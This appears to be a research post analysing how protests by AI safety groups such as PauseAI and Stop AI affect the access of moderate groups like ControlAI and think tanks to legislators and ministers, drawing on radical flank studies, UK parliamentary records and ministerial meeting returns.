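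Whether a formal seat exists depends on the country and the body. The EU's AI Act provides for an advisory forum with members from civil society, so seats exist there, at least on paper. Britain's AI Security Institute only tests and advises, so a seat there would be more like ACT UP's seats at the NIH than its later ones at the FDA. Where there is no suitable committee, campaigners would first have to persuade officials to create one. Even the FDA, which already had committees, took several years to put the first patient representative on one.

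## How one group's protests affect another group's access

A think tank that has never organised a march may still gain or lose meetings because another group held one. Sociologists call the effect of a movement's more confrontational groups on its moderate ones the radical flank effect. Whether it helps or hurts the moderates depends on how officials see the groups.

Protests by one group can improve moderate groups' access if officials notice the contrast. When activists are blocking roads, a policy researcher may seem unusually reasonable, and a minister may prefer talking to the researcher to dealing with the activists. But moderate groups can lose access if officials can't tell the groups apart, or expect that journalists and political opponents won't. Even a minister who knows that the researcher had nothing to do with the roadblock may not want to explain that publicly.

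A protest can make another group seem both riskier to meet and more reasonable. The official in the earlier invented example valued a group's information at 3 and its legitimacy at 2, and agreed to meet only if the chance of embarrassment, p, was below 0.3. Suppose a think tank has a p of 0.05, and a protest group working on the same subject has a p of 0.8. If the official assigns a share s of the protesters' risk to the think tank, the think tank's p becomes 0.05 + 0.8s, and it keeps its meeting as long as s is below about 0.31. If the protest also raises the think tank's legitimacy from 2 to 3 by making it look more reasonable, the official will accept a p of up to 0.4, and the think tank keeps its meeting as long as s is below about 0.44.

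### Effects on money and public support

The sociologist Herbert Haines, who named the radical flank effect, looked for evidence of it in donations. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), he traced the outside income of the main American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970. Moderate organisations such as the National Urban League received far more in the late 1960s, after other activists had turned to Black Power and riots had broken out in many cities. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, which had become more radical, lost much of its outside support. Haines concluded that the radicals had, on balance, helped the moderates raise money.

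A foundation choosing whom to fund is in a similar position to an official choosing whom to meet, so this is some evidence about access. But civil rights had also become a much bigger national issue by the late 1960s, and donors might have given more to moderates even if there had been no radicals. Donors can also fund a group without listening to it.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. The researchers kept the description of a moderate faction the same and varied the faction described alongside it. Participants supported the moderates more when the other faction used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, because the moderates then seemed less radical.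 Radical demands did not have this effect. PauseAI combines a radical demand with lawful tactics, so it may do less than Stop AI to make a think tank look moderate.

Simpson also worked with Markus Ostarek and others on a study of a real protest, *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to about 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But a United Nations climate conference opened at about the same time and may have accounted for some of the change.

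Both studies may overestimate how much moderate AI safety groups would gain, because few voters could name even one AI safety group or say how it differed from another. By contrast, most people in Britain could probably tell Friends of the Earth from Just Stop Oil, since Friends of the Earth had been campaigning there for half a century, and Simpson's participants had the two factions described to them.

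None of these studies measured whether officials became more willing to meet anybody. Public support might make a moderate group more useful to a minister, but a rise of three percentage points probably wouldn't change many decisions about meetings.

Cathy Rogers, who worked on the Just Stop Oil study, makes a stronger claim about Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. She is a consultant to Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. Transformer reports that the lab, based on its research, credits the unpopular blockades with drawing much more attention to home insulation. Insulate Britain declared that its direct action had failed, but more moderate groups then gained support and won policy changes.

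This claim is about influence. Energy prices also rose sharply over the same period, which gave the government another reason to care about insulation. Ministerial meeting records could show whether the moderate groups met ministers more often after the blockades, and whether groups working on other energy issues did too. Rogers also accepts that violence can have the opposite effect and damage a whole movement's reputation.

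### Whether officials can tell AI safety groups apart

Leicht accepts that vocal activists can help moderates, as long as people see the two as clearly distinct. He doubts AI safety groups can keep that distinction clear. Only a small expert audience knows the field's arguments and history, so a protest that gets on the news will shape what everybody else thinks of the field. Its opponents will also blame the whole field for the protesters' worst mistakes, and shared funders will make the two easy to link. He points to the damage AI safety suffered after the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud. Bankman-Fried had been the best-known supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work.

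Rebranding as "AI security" might not help either. Leicht imagines a "head of AI security" asking Congress to limit the open release of AI models. His listeners soon notice that he looks a lot like the head of AI safety they have known for years.

The connections Leicht worries about exist. Governments have invited the Future of Life Institute to closed forums and summits, and it is also PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Both of Stop AI's founders used to be involved in PauseAI. In April 2026 someone who had worked on MIRI's book about superintelligence joined a PauseAI US organiser for a meeting at a congressional office, though in a personal capacity.

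The groups have also tried to separate themselves. Holly Elmore told Goldman that she had expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law, and that her organisation vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages. PauseAI is therefore moderate compared with Stop AI but radical compared with a think tank. An official who knows this could easily distinguish the three, but one who has only seen the names "PauseAI" and "Stop AI" in a headline might not.

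Some funders seem to have distanced themselves from public campaigners well before Leicht urged them to. A commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a 2023 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Elmore's view that many institutions in the movement would not fund public campaigning for a pause because it could jeopardise their influence. If she was right, campaigners had already missed out on money because these institutions feared guilt by association, whether or not any official would have linked the two.

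There is little evidence for the fear that one group's protests reduce another group's access. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a LessWrong post that favours reaching the general public, predicts that small protests will make "those crazy fringe protestors" many people's first impression of AI risk. A critic in the comments called this a strong conclusion with no evidence. The author asked for evidence that small protests help, and the critic replied that large protests have to start as small ones. Another commenter disagreed, recalling campaigns in Germany that had started with big protests. None of them offered a measurement of how such protests affect other groups.

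### After the threat and the firebombing

Two incidents are a harsher test than any march. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told the police that one of Stop AI's two founders was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence, and he then disappeared. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence.

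On 10 April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who faces a charge of attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as ambiguous. Stop AI said he had joined its online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting there when told it would.

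Other safety groups quickly distanced themselves, including some with no known connection to the suspect. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, issued a statement the same day saying violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, says in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy, 2026) that it is not unusual for movements like this one to produce a radical flank.

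Some commentators then did what Leicht had predicted. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, from a partisan newsletter, connects the attack to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk and to the Future of Life Institute's films and research. It argues that people who believe extinction is near have no good reason to stop at petitions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, objected to grouping violent opponents of technology with people who want regulation or a pause.

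However, commentators do not decide which groups get meetings with officials. Goldman's article describes no official cutting off a safety group, but it appeared only five days after the attack and quotes no officials. An official who had become wary might stop answering emails, and the press and the groups might not notice.

The best available evidence on officials' behaviour comes from visits to congressional offices that PauseAI US had already arranged for its supporters when the attack happened. The visits took place on 13 and 14 April, three and four days after the attack. Elmore was on her way to Washington to prepare when it happened, and reporters were soon asking her about the suspect. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account, describes meetings with staff that an organiser had scheduled for at least sixty people. Staff in one office asked to move a meeting earlier,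 and two of them attended. In another office, a member of Congress dropped in briefly between votes.

At least some offices therefore kept their appointments with PauseAI US, the group that the press was linking to the suspect. Those offices seem unlikely to shut out a think tank with a weaker connection to him. But the account doesn't mention the attack, so it isn't clear whether the staff had heard about it. The offices had also agreed to the meetings before the attack, and cancelling on a constituent who has flown to Washington is harder than ignoring a new request. The account's author supports PauseAI's work and describes only a few of the meetings.

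Congressional staff also had no particular reason to feel threatened by an attack on a company executive, but local officials may have felt differently. Duffy reports that three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman after a data centre was approved in his district, and left a note opposing data centres. If officials see themselves as targets, they may be more cautious about meeting anyone who campaigns on AI, to protect their safety as well as their reputation.

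A better test would compare changes in access between two groups that had not protested themselves. One could be the Future of Life Institute, which funds PauseAI, and the other a similar organisation that shares no funders or staff with PauseAI. If officials began accepting fewer of the institute's meeting requests after 10 April, but not fewer of the other organisation's, the institute's link to PauseAI would be a likely explanation.

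### When the quiet groups became the target

Keeping away from protesters may not protect a policy organisation, because opponents can have other reasons to attack it. In October 2023, a week before PauseAI's protests in seven locations, Politico attacked the part of the field that had worked most quietly. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described how Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped to set up. The three senators working most closely with Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

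The critics in the article objected to the money and the secrecy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws that could affect their funder's interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. A researcher at the think tank RAND had sent a proposal for licensing AI developers to about 40 congressional staff, and had asked other recipients not to post it publicly online. RAND said the researcher asked because the proposal was unfinished, but the request looked secretive in the article.

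Horizon replied that it did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy denied that financial interests motivated its grants. The article also mentions the Center for AI Safety's public statement on extinction and notes that Open Philanthropy had funded the center. But its main targets were fellows and researchers who advised officials privately, and they looked suspicious even without a protest.

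The offices that hosted the fellows mostly defended the arrangement. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said his office benefited from fellows' expertise, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time. Supporters and critics both attributed the network's growth largely to Washington's shortage of staff who understood technology. Officials tolerated some bad publicity to get information they could not easily find elsewhere, as exchange theory would predict.

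The fellowships continued after the criticism. About two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others in the White House and two departments. Some of these placements may have come before the Politico article. But Jim Banks, a Republican who joined the Senate in 2025, had hosted a fellow, so at least one office apparently accepted a fellow after the article appeared. Fellows work for their host offices and don't represent Horizon there, so a placement is not quite the same as access for an AI safety group.

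The executive branch became more hostile. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" linked to effective altruism (Roytburg, 2025). He said this before the lockdown at OpenAI's offices later that month, so the lockdown can't have prompted his remark.

The attacks intensified in September 2026, after several AI company leaders called for slower development. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that one of its under secretaries called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of the Anthropic researcher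 who warned about superintelligence.

A week later, a memo by one of Trump's outside political advisers was circulating in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo portrayed effective altruism as a cultish fringe that had "built the AI-doom pipeline", and placed Dario Amodei among its founders. Amodei says he isn't a member. The memo's complaints, as the article describes them, had little to do with street protest. They concerned veganism, abortion, shrimp and rights for digital minds, and the memo also brought up Bankman-Fried.

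The same article reports that, months before the memo, Amodei's staff asked about him meeting the president, and White House officials advised against it. Direct accounts like this are rare. One senior official explained that Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump. Anthropic is a company, and it had fallen out with the administration over other matters, so the case is weak evidence of how officials treat non-profits. It does show that someone who publicly criticises the loudest AI safety campaigners can still be unwelcome.

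These attacks support half of Leicht's argument, that officials and their allies treat separate organisations as one network. They identify the network by its donors, personal ties and beliefs. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that political money galvanises opponents and raises suspicion when it flows too narrowly and visibly. But the attacks give little evidence that officials distrust the experts because of the protesters. Protest could still make matters worse by giving hostile officials another example to use, and nobody can know how they would have treated the think tanks without PauseAI.

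Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics of the administration described its attacks as a distraction from growing public concern about AI. If the critics are right, officials who want to discredit AI safety will use whatever association is available. A think tank could then cut every tie with PauseAI and still face the same accusations if it kept the same donors.

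## AI campaigners' access to legislators

AI safety groups have found British legislators much easier to reach than the Trump White House. ControlAI is the best-documented example because its staff have published figures on whom they met and what they asked for. They brief politicians privately but also campaign publicly through newspaper articles, online videos and a tool that helps people email their representatives.

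García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes how ControlAI began its work in Britain. In September 2024 its staff knew nobody in Parliament, so they wrote to as many politicians as they could to ask for meetings. At each meeting they explained why they thought superintelligence could cause human extinction, then asked the politician to sign a public statement. Later they advised supporters on debates and amendments.

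Politicians who sign the statement note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They also say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask the UK to deliver the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful AI. They do not have to predict extinction themselves or call for a ban. Even so, the MPs and aides who saw an early version warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

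García Martínez says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find, partly because signing felt riskier when few colleagues had done it. The number then rose steadily to between 40 and 50. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to get. This fits Maxime Fournes's argument that the tenth politician to take up the subject risks less than the first, although here the subject seems to have become respectable mainly through private briefings.

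By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to politicians in person and 14 only to their staff. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. About 59 of the briefings were therefore with MPs or their staff, and the House of Commons has 650 MPs. To judge how open Parliament was, we would also need to know how many politicians declined or never replied.

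By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed up to ControlAI's campaign, according to a comparison of British campaigns that lgonza and a co-author wrote using ControlAI's data. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three staff did the parliamentary work and held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI went on to sign. That rate is high, but politicians who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who don't.

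### What the public campaign added

ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers have sent politicians over 10,000 emails, but lgonza and a co-author attribute only about 5 to 10 signatures, or 4% to 8% of the total, to these emails. The emailing also grew mainly in the second half of 2025, when ControlAI had already been briefing politicians for most of a year.

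The briefings don't account for every signature. Even if all 160 meetings had been with politicians who hadn't yet signed, a success rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so politicians must have signed in some other way. Some signed by email or before their meeting had properly started, and colleagues who had already signed may have persuaded some of them.

The emails may also have helped in ways the estimate doesn't include. García Martínez says they made MPs more aware of the problem when support was beginning to spread on its own. If an MP agreed to a briefing because a dozen constituents had written, and signed at the end, ControlAI could easily have credited the signature to the briefing.

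Public campaigning therefore did not keep ControlAI out of these meetings, but it doesn't explain most of them. The meetings are also not good evidence about protest, because ControlAI's campaign in Britain relied on the media and on asking supporters to email politicians rather than on marches. Asking supporters to email politicians is conventional mobilisation, which was associated with more parliamentary contact in the Danish survey.

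### What peers said on the record

ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* claims that the group "sparked" two debates in the House of Lords, both in January 2026. Hansard, Parliament's official record, confirms that the group was involved (republished by Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the first debate, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, and Baroness Ritchie, from Labour, mentioned its "helpful briefings". In the second, Lord Hunt, who had secured the debate, and Baroness Foster both thanked the group for its support.

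"Sparked" may still be too strong. Fairfax told the House that he had first spoken about these dangers in his twenties, after reading a book, and again two years before the debate. Both speeches came before ControlAI began its briefings, so he might have raised the subject again without its help. Peers also had other sources. One quoted a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, and another had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute.

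ControlAI had helped to get its subject discussed in Lord Hunt's debate, which was about whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Five of the ten peers who spoke before the minister broadly supported a moratorium, which ControlAI favoured, but the other five did not accept the idea. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium desirable but impossible in the short term, Lord Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce it, and Lord Patel said moratoriums would not work. Lord Markham feared that a one-sided halt would help North Korea or terrorists develop the technology first. Lord Stevenson wanted the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress it.

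Supporting the statement did not commit a politician to calling for a ban. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among its supporters. In the first debate he asked for an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence and better international coordination, but not for a ban.

Neither minister promised a law. Lord Leong, answering the first debate, said that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point where people use it. Baroness Lloyd, answering the second, said she could not speculate about legislation. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that peers had also raised superintelligence at question time on 26 January. Ministers have to answer whatever peers raise, so their replies don't show that they would have agreed to meet ControlAI. lgonza and a co-author found only about one documented ministerial meeting with the group.

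### From a statement to a bill

In March 2026 ControlAI's supporters moved on to proposing legislation. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled an amendment that ControlAI had helped to draft to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported it, including a former Conservative science minister, but the government did not. In September Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar amendment in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

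ControlAI had also drafted a complete bill, and its website invited any MP to table it. Sobel introduced it as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* says the bill would ban AI systems that could seriously damage British security by overriding or evading the human authorities. It would also restrict work that might lead to such systems, create criminal offences with possible prison sentences, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

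An MP who introduces a bill written by a campaign group is plainly listening to the group. But any backbencher can introduce a bill, and Out-Law says very few such bills become law, because they need parliamentary time and government support. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government said this bill was not the "right approach", although it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that Parliament scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November and that the government had rejected the idea of a kill switch.

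*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that a week after the bill appeared, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. That is somewhat fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. But the request to Burnham had been open for much less time, and the two lists may contain different people, so the difference may not mean that a ban is harder to support than regulation. The request also followed the attack on Hugging Face and the Anthropic researcher's resignation, which may have persuaded some of the 70.

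The number of supporters of the original statement seems to have changed little that summer. It was "more than 125" on 30 July, when Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, interviewed Baroness Berger, who was leading the campaign in the Lords. Sobel gave almost the same figure in an article shortly before he introduced the bill. ControlAI may have stopped seeking signatures to concentrate on the bill, or run out of politicians who were easy to persuade.

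A public signature is good evidence of access, because the politician has heard the request and agreed to be seen with the group. The members of Congress who praised Soares and Yudkowsky's book in private would not support it publicly. But signing is much less risky for a government MP than voting against the government. Neither Lords debate could end in a vote, so neither showed how many of ControlAI's supporters would vote that way. It is also unclear whether ControlAI influenced the narrower measures that the government was considering, since the summer's security incidents gave ministers a strong reason to consider them anyway.

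### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight British campaigns and conclude that it recruited parliamentarians about as fast as any of them, with fewer staff and advantages. The table gives their figures.

| Campaign | Request | Who agreed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sign a statement on superintelligence and binding regulation | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months |
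| Zero Hour | Back a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | Sign a motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years |
| People's Pledge | Support an EU referendum | 87 MPs | About 12 months |
| Results UK | Join cross-party groups | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years |
| Conservative Environment Network | Endorse broad principles | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years |
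| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Sign letters opposing net zero policies | About 50 signatories | About 3 years |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Sign a pledge | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Make a voting pledge | 223,737 voters | About 12 months |

These campaigns asked politicians for very different things. Joining a cross-party group, as Results UK asked, commits a politician to almost nothing, and the comparison notes that signing a parliamentary motion also requires little commitment. But it rates ControlAI's request as a high commitment, equal to backing Zero Hour's bill. That rating seems too high, because a bill contains specific duties that a politician may have to defend, while ControlAI's statement calls for regulation without specifying its contents. Labour had also promised binding regulation, so a Labour MP who signed was asking the government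 to keep that promise.

ControlAI's speed also depends on which supporters are counted. It had about 46 MPs after 16 months, or about 35 a year. Zero Hour recruited MPs at the same rate, reaching 192 in 5.5 years, while the People's Pledge recruited 87 a year and the Big Ask almost 118. ControlAI was faster than Zero Hour overall only because it recruited more peers, about 35 a year against about 10, and because its total includes members of devolved legislatures, whom Zero Hour's total excludes. These figures also count ControlAI's campaign from December 2024. Counting from September 2024, when García Martínez says the briefings began, would reduce its rate to about 28 MPs a year.

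However, these averages make long campaigns look slower, because campaigns usually sign up the most willing politicians first. Zero Hour might look much faster if we had figures for its first 16 months. ControlAI also had a harder subject. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour launched, and the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and got Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. Few British politicians had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI first wrote to them.

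ControlAI's emails may have achieved little because there were too few for MPs to notice, rather than because public pressure doesn't work on this subject. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, roughly 300 for each constituency, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI's 10,000 emails come to about 15 for each MP, even if all of them went to MPs.

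Another weakness is that the eight campaigns in the comparison were hand-picked for variety from well-known and fairly successful ones, and two of them did not recruit members of parliament (MPs) at all. A better method would be to set a rule in advance, such as including every campaign since 2015 that asked MPs to sign a named policy statement, and count the failures too. Without the failures, nobody can tell how ControlAI compares with an ordinary campaign.

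lgonza and the co-author also belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and has some of ControlAI's staff among its founders. ControlAI commented on their draft. They declare all this and invite criticism, but their comparison also recommends ControlAI to donors as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Somebody without those ties should repeat it before donors rely on the ranking. The basic finding that a small group got many meetings is more secure, because politicians have confirmed ControlAI's help in Parliament.

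### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has since tried the same approach abroad. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reported in March that it had briefed a total of 279 lawmakers, as well as more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. With one employee each in Canada and Germany, it had increased the number of lawmakers briefed in those two countries from about 50 to more than 100 in two months.

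Miotti also says the Canadian briefings led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk. He testified, as did witnesses from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. An invitation to testify is stronger evidence of access than a signature, because only the committee can offer it. The institute had organised the 2023 letter, so calling publicly for a halt evidently did not disqualify these witnesses. But only ControlAI's own account connects its briefings to the hearings, and a committee studying AI at the time might have invited well-known critics such as Max Tegmark anyway.

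ControlAI met with staff more often in the United States than in Britain, where nine out of ten introductory briefings were with the politicians themselves. In about nine months, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees, it met 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices, according to lgonza and the co-author. The difference may be due more to how the two legislatures work than to how welcome ControlAI was, because members of Congress have far more staff than MPs and leave more meetings to them.

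In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti says that ControlAI shared a draft bill with congressional offices from both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence on 23 and 24 September 2026, and both went to committees, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. ControlAI's draft may have had little influence on these bills. Casar's bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, whereas Miotti says that ControlAI's draft would let other AI development continue. Sanders had also heard from other campaigners, including Soares and Yudkowsky in February 2026.

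### PauseAI UK's access alongside its protests

PauseAI UK provides better evidence about protest, because it organises marches and also approaches politicians. In August 2025, the same summer as its small London protest, it published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its public commitments on AI safety. PauseAI UK (2026) says in written evidence to Parliament that more than 60 British politicians signed the letter. Protesting evidently did not put them off, although the letter asked little of them. It criticised a company over a promise the company had already made and did not ask for a pause, so a politician who thought PauseAI's main demand absurd could still have signed.

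The complaint was that Google DeepMind had not let the AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK has suggested that the letter contributed, but the timing alone doesn't show this. TIME had already reported the complaint, which might have embarrassed the company into granting access, and the institute could have pressed for it in private. Evidence of when Google made the decision, and of what its staff said about the letter at the time, would help settle this. Even if PauseAI UK is right, the letter would show influence over a company, not access to legislators.

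On 10 December 2025 MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they cannot vote. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened the debate, and the minister Kanishka Narayan replied for the government (Parallel Parliament transcript, 2025). PauseAI UK told Parliament in written evidence that it "assisted in the organisation" of the debate. It has told potential donors that it proposed the debate, sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches. The claim to Parliament deserves more confidence because it is more modest and MPs could easily have contradicted it.

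The two groups' claims may also overlap. García Martínez cites MPs' calls for a ban on superintelligence in debates that December as a sign that ControlAI's message was spreading. Some MPs had probably heard from both groups, and some may have signed both the letter and the statement, so adding the two totals would exaggerate how many politicians AI campaigners had reached.

According to PauseAI, the speakers at its February 2026 conference in the European Parliament included Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the AI Act, and Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of the Parliament. Several of the volunteers who attended later met their own representatives. The two senior politicians' public appearance with a protest group is a clear sign of access, since they could have declined without giving a reason. But they may have been unusually sympathetic, and the conference programme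 doesn't show whether the protests kept other politicians away.

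## AI safety groups' access to ministers and regulators

ControlAI has had far less contact with ministers than with MPs and peers. lgonza and a co-author searched British government disclosures for meetings about AI between October 2024 and December 2025. They found at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and organisations that promote AI, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy, they found 314 meetings with those companies and organisations and none with ControlAI.

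This comparison is between one small group and a whole industry. More than 50 organisations shared the 530 meetings, or roughly ten each if no meeting involved more than one of them. That is still about ten times ControlAI's total, but the companies also had many more people available to request meetings. Twelve AI organisations employed outside lobbying firms, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each used three. ControlAI's small parliamentary team concentrated on backbenchers, and we don't know how many ministers it asked to meet.

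The records also omit some of ControlAI's access. lgonza and the co-author say the group briefed the prime minister's office. The government doesn't have to list a briefing for the prime minister's staff as a ministerial meeting, even though it could matter more than ten minutes with a junior minister.

### Checking the British count

According to the comparison, industry outnumbered other voices by 8.7 to 1 in DSIT's meetings on AI. It lists 37 meetings for Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, and 28 for all non-industry voices together. These figures don't obviously fit the total of 314 industry meetings, which would give a ratio of 11.2 to 1. The ratio of 8.7 may leave out roundtables that mixed companies with charities, but the article doesn't explain the difference. Industry had far more meetings at either ratio.

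Two other counts support that conclusion. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) found that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had 15 meetings with seven large technology companies from January to March 2025, up from ten in the previous quarter. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted 90 ministerial meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the second half of 2024. Senior officials at DSIT and the Cabinet Office met the same companies another 47 times. Not all of those 137 meetings were about AI.

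The government records meetings inconsistently, so anyone repeating the count would have to make many small decisions. For 26 November 2025, DSIT (2026) lists ten entries in which the new technology secretary, Liz Kendall, heard how business had reacted to the Budget, and the software company Sage appears in two of them. The ten entries probably describe a single roundtable, but other roundtables with 20 organisations take up only one entry.

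Errors in the returns can also hide or misdescribe meetings. The return for the last quarter of 2024, DSIT (2025), lists Kyle as meeting "Anthopi", which a search for Anthropic would miss. It also lists him as discussing AI safety with "Ada Lovelace", presumably the Ada Lovelace Institute. In the next return, DSIT (2025), a group of privacy campaigners and consumer organisations appears to have met a minister to discuss the UK Space Agency, but somebody almost certainly copied that purpose from another meeting.

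### Did quieter groups do better?

Policy and research organisations that work on AI, but don't hold protests or ask the public to email politicians, are a better comparison for ControlAI than Google is. Google differs from ControlAI in almost every other way as well, so the gap between the two can't show whether campaigning reduces a group's access. The table counts the policy and research organisations' appearances in DSIT's five quarterly returns from October 2024 to December 2025. "Listed alone" means no other organisation shares the entry.

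| Organisation | Listed alone | Listed with others | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 3 | 4 | AI safety, AI strategy, data law, public attitudes |
| Center for AI Safety | 1 | 0 | AI safety and online safety |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 0 | 1 | AI and jobs |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 0 | 1 | Engineering biology |
| Epoch AI | 0 | 1 | Energy for AI |
| ControlAI | 0 | 0 | None |
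| PauseAI | 0 | 0 | None |

The Ada Lovelace Institute had much more access than the other groups. It studies how AI and data affect society, and ministers wanted its views on several subjects that have little to do with superintelligence. Its last appearance in DSIT (2025) was at a July 2025 roundtable on public attitudes to AI, with trade unionists, consumer groups and charities. Ministers seem to think of the institute early when they want an independent view on AI and society, which is close to what Halpin and Fraussen call prominence.

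The other four quiet organisations work on advanced AI or on catastrophic risks more generally, so they have more in common with ControlAI and PauseAI. Together they appeared four times in fifteen months, and only once to discuss AI safety. For the roundtable on jobs, for example, DSIT (2025) lists the Centre for the Governance of AI and ten other participants, including Google DeepMind, McKinsey and the Trades Union Congress.

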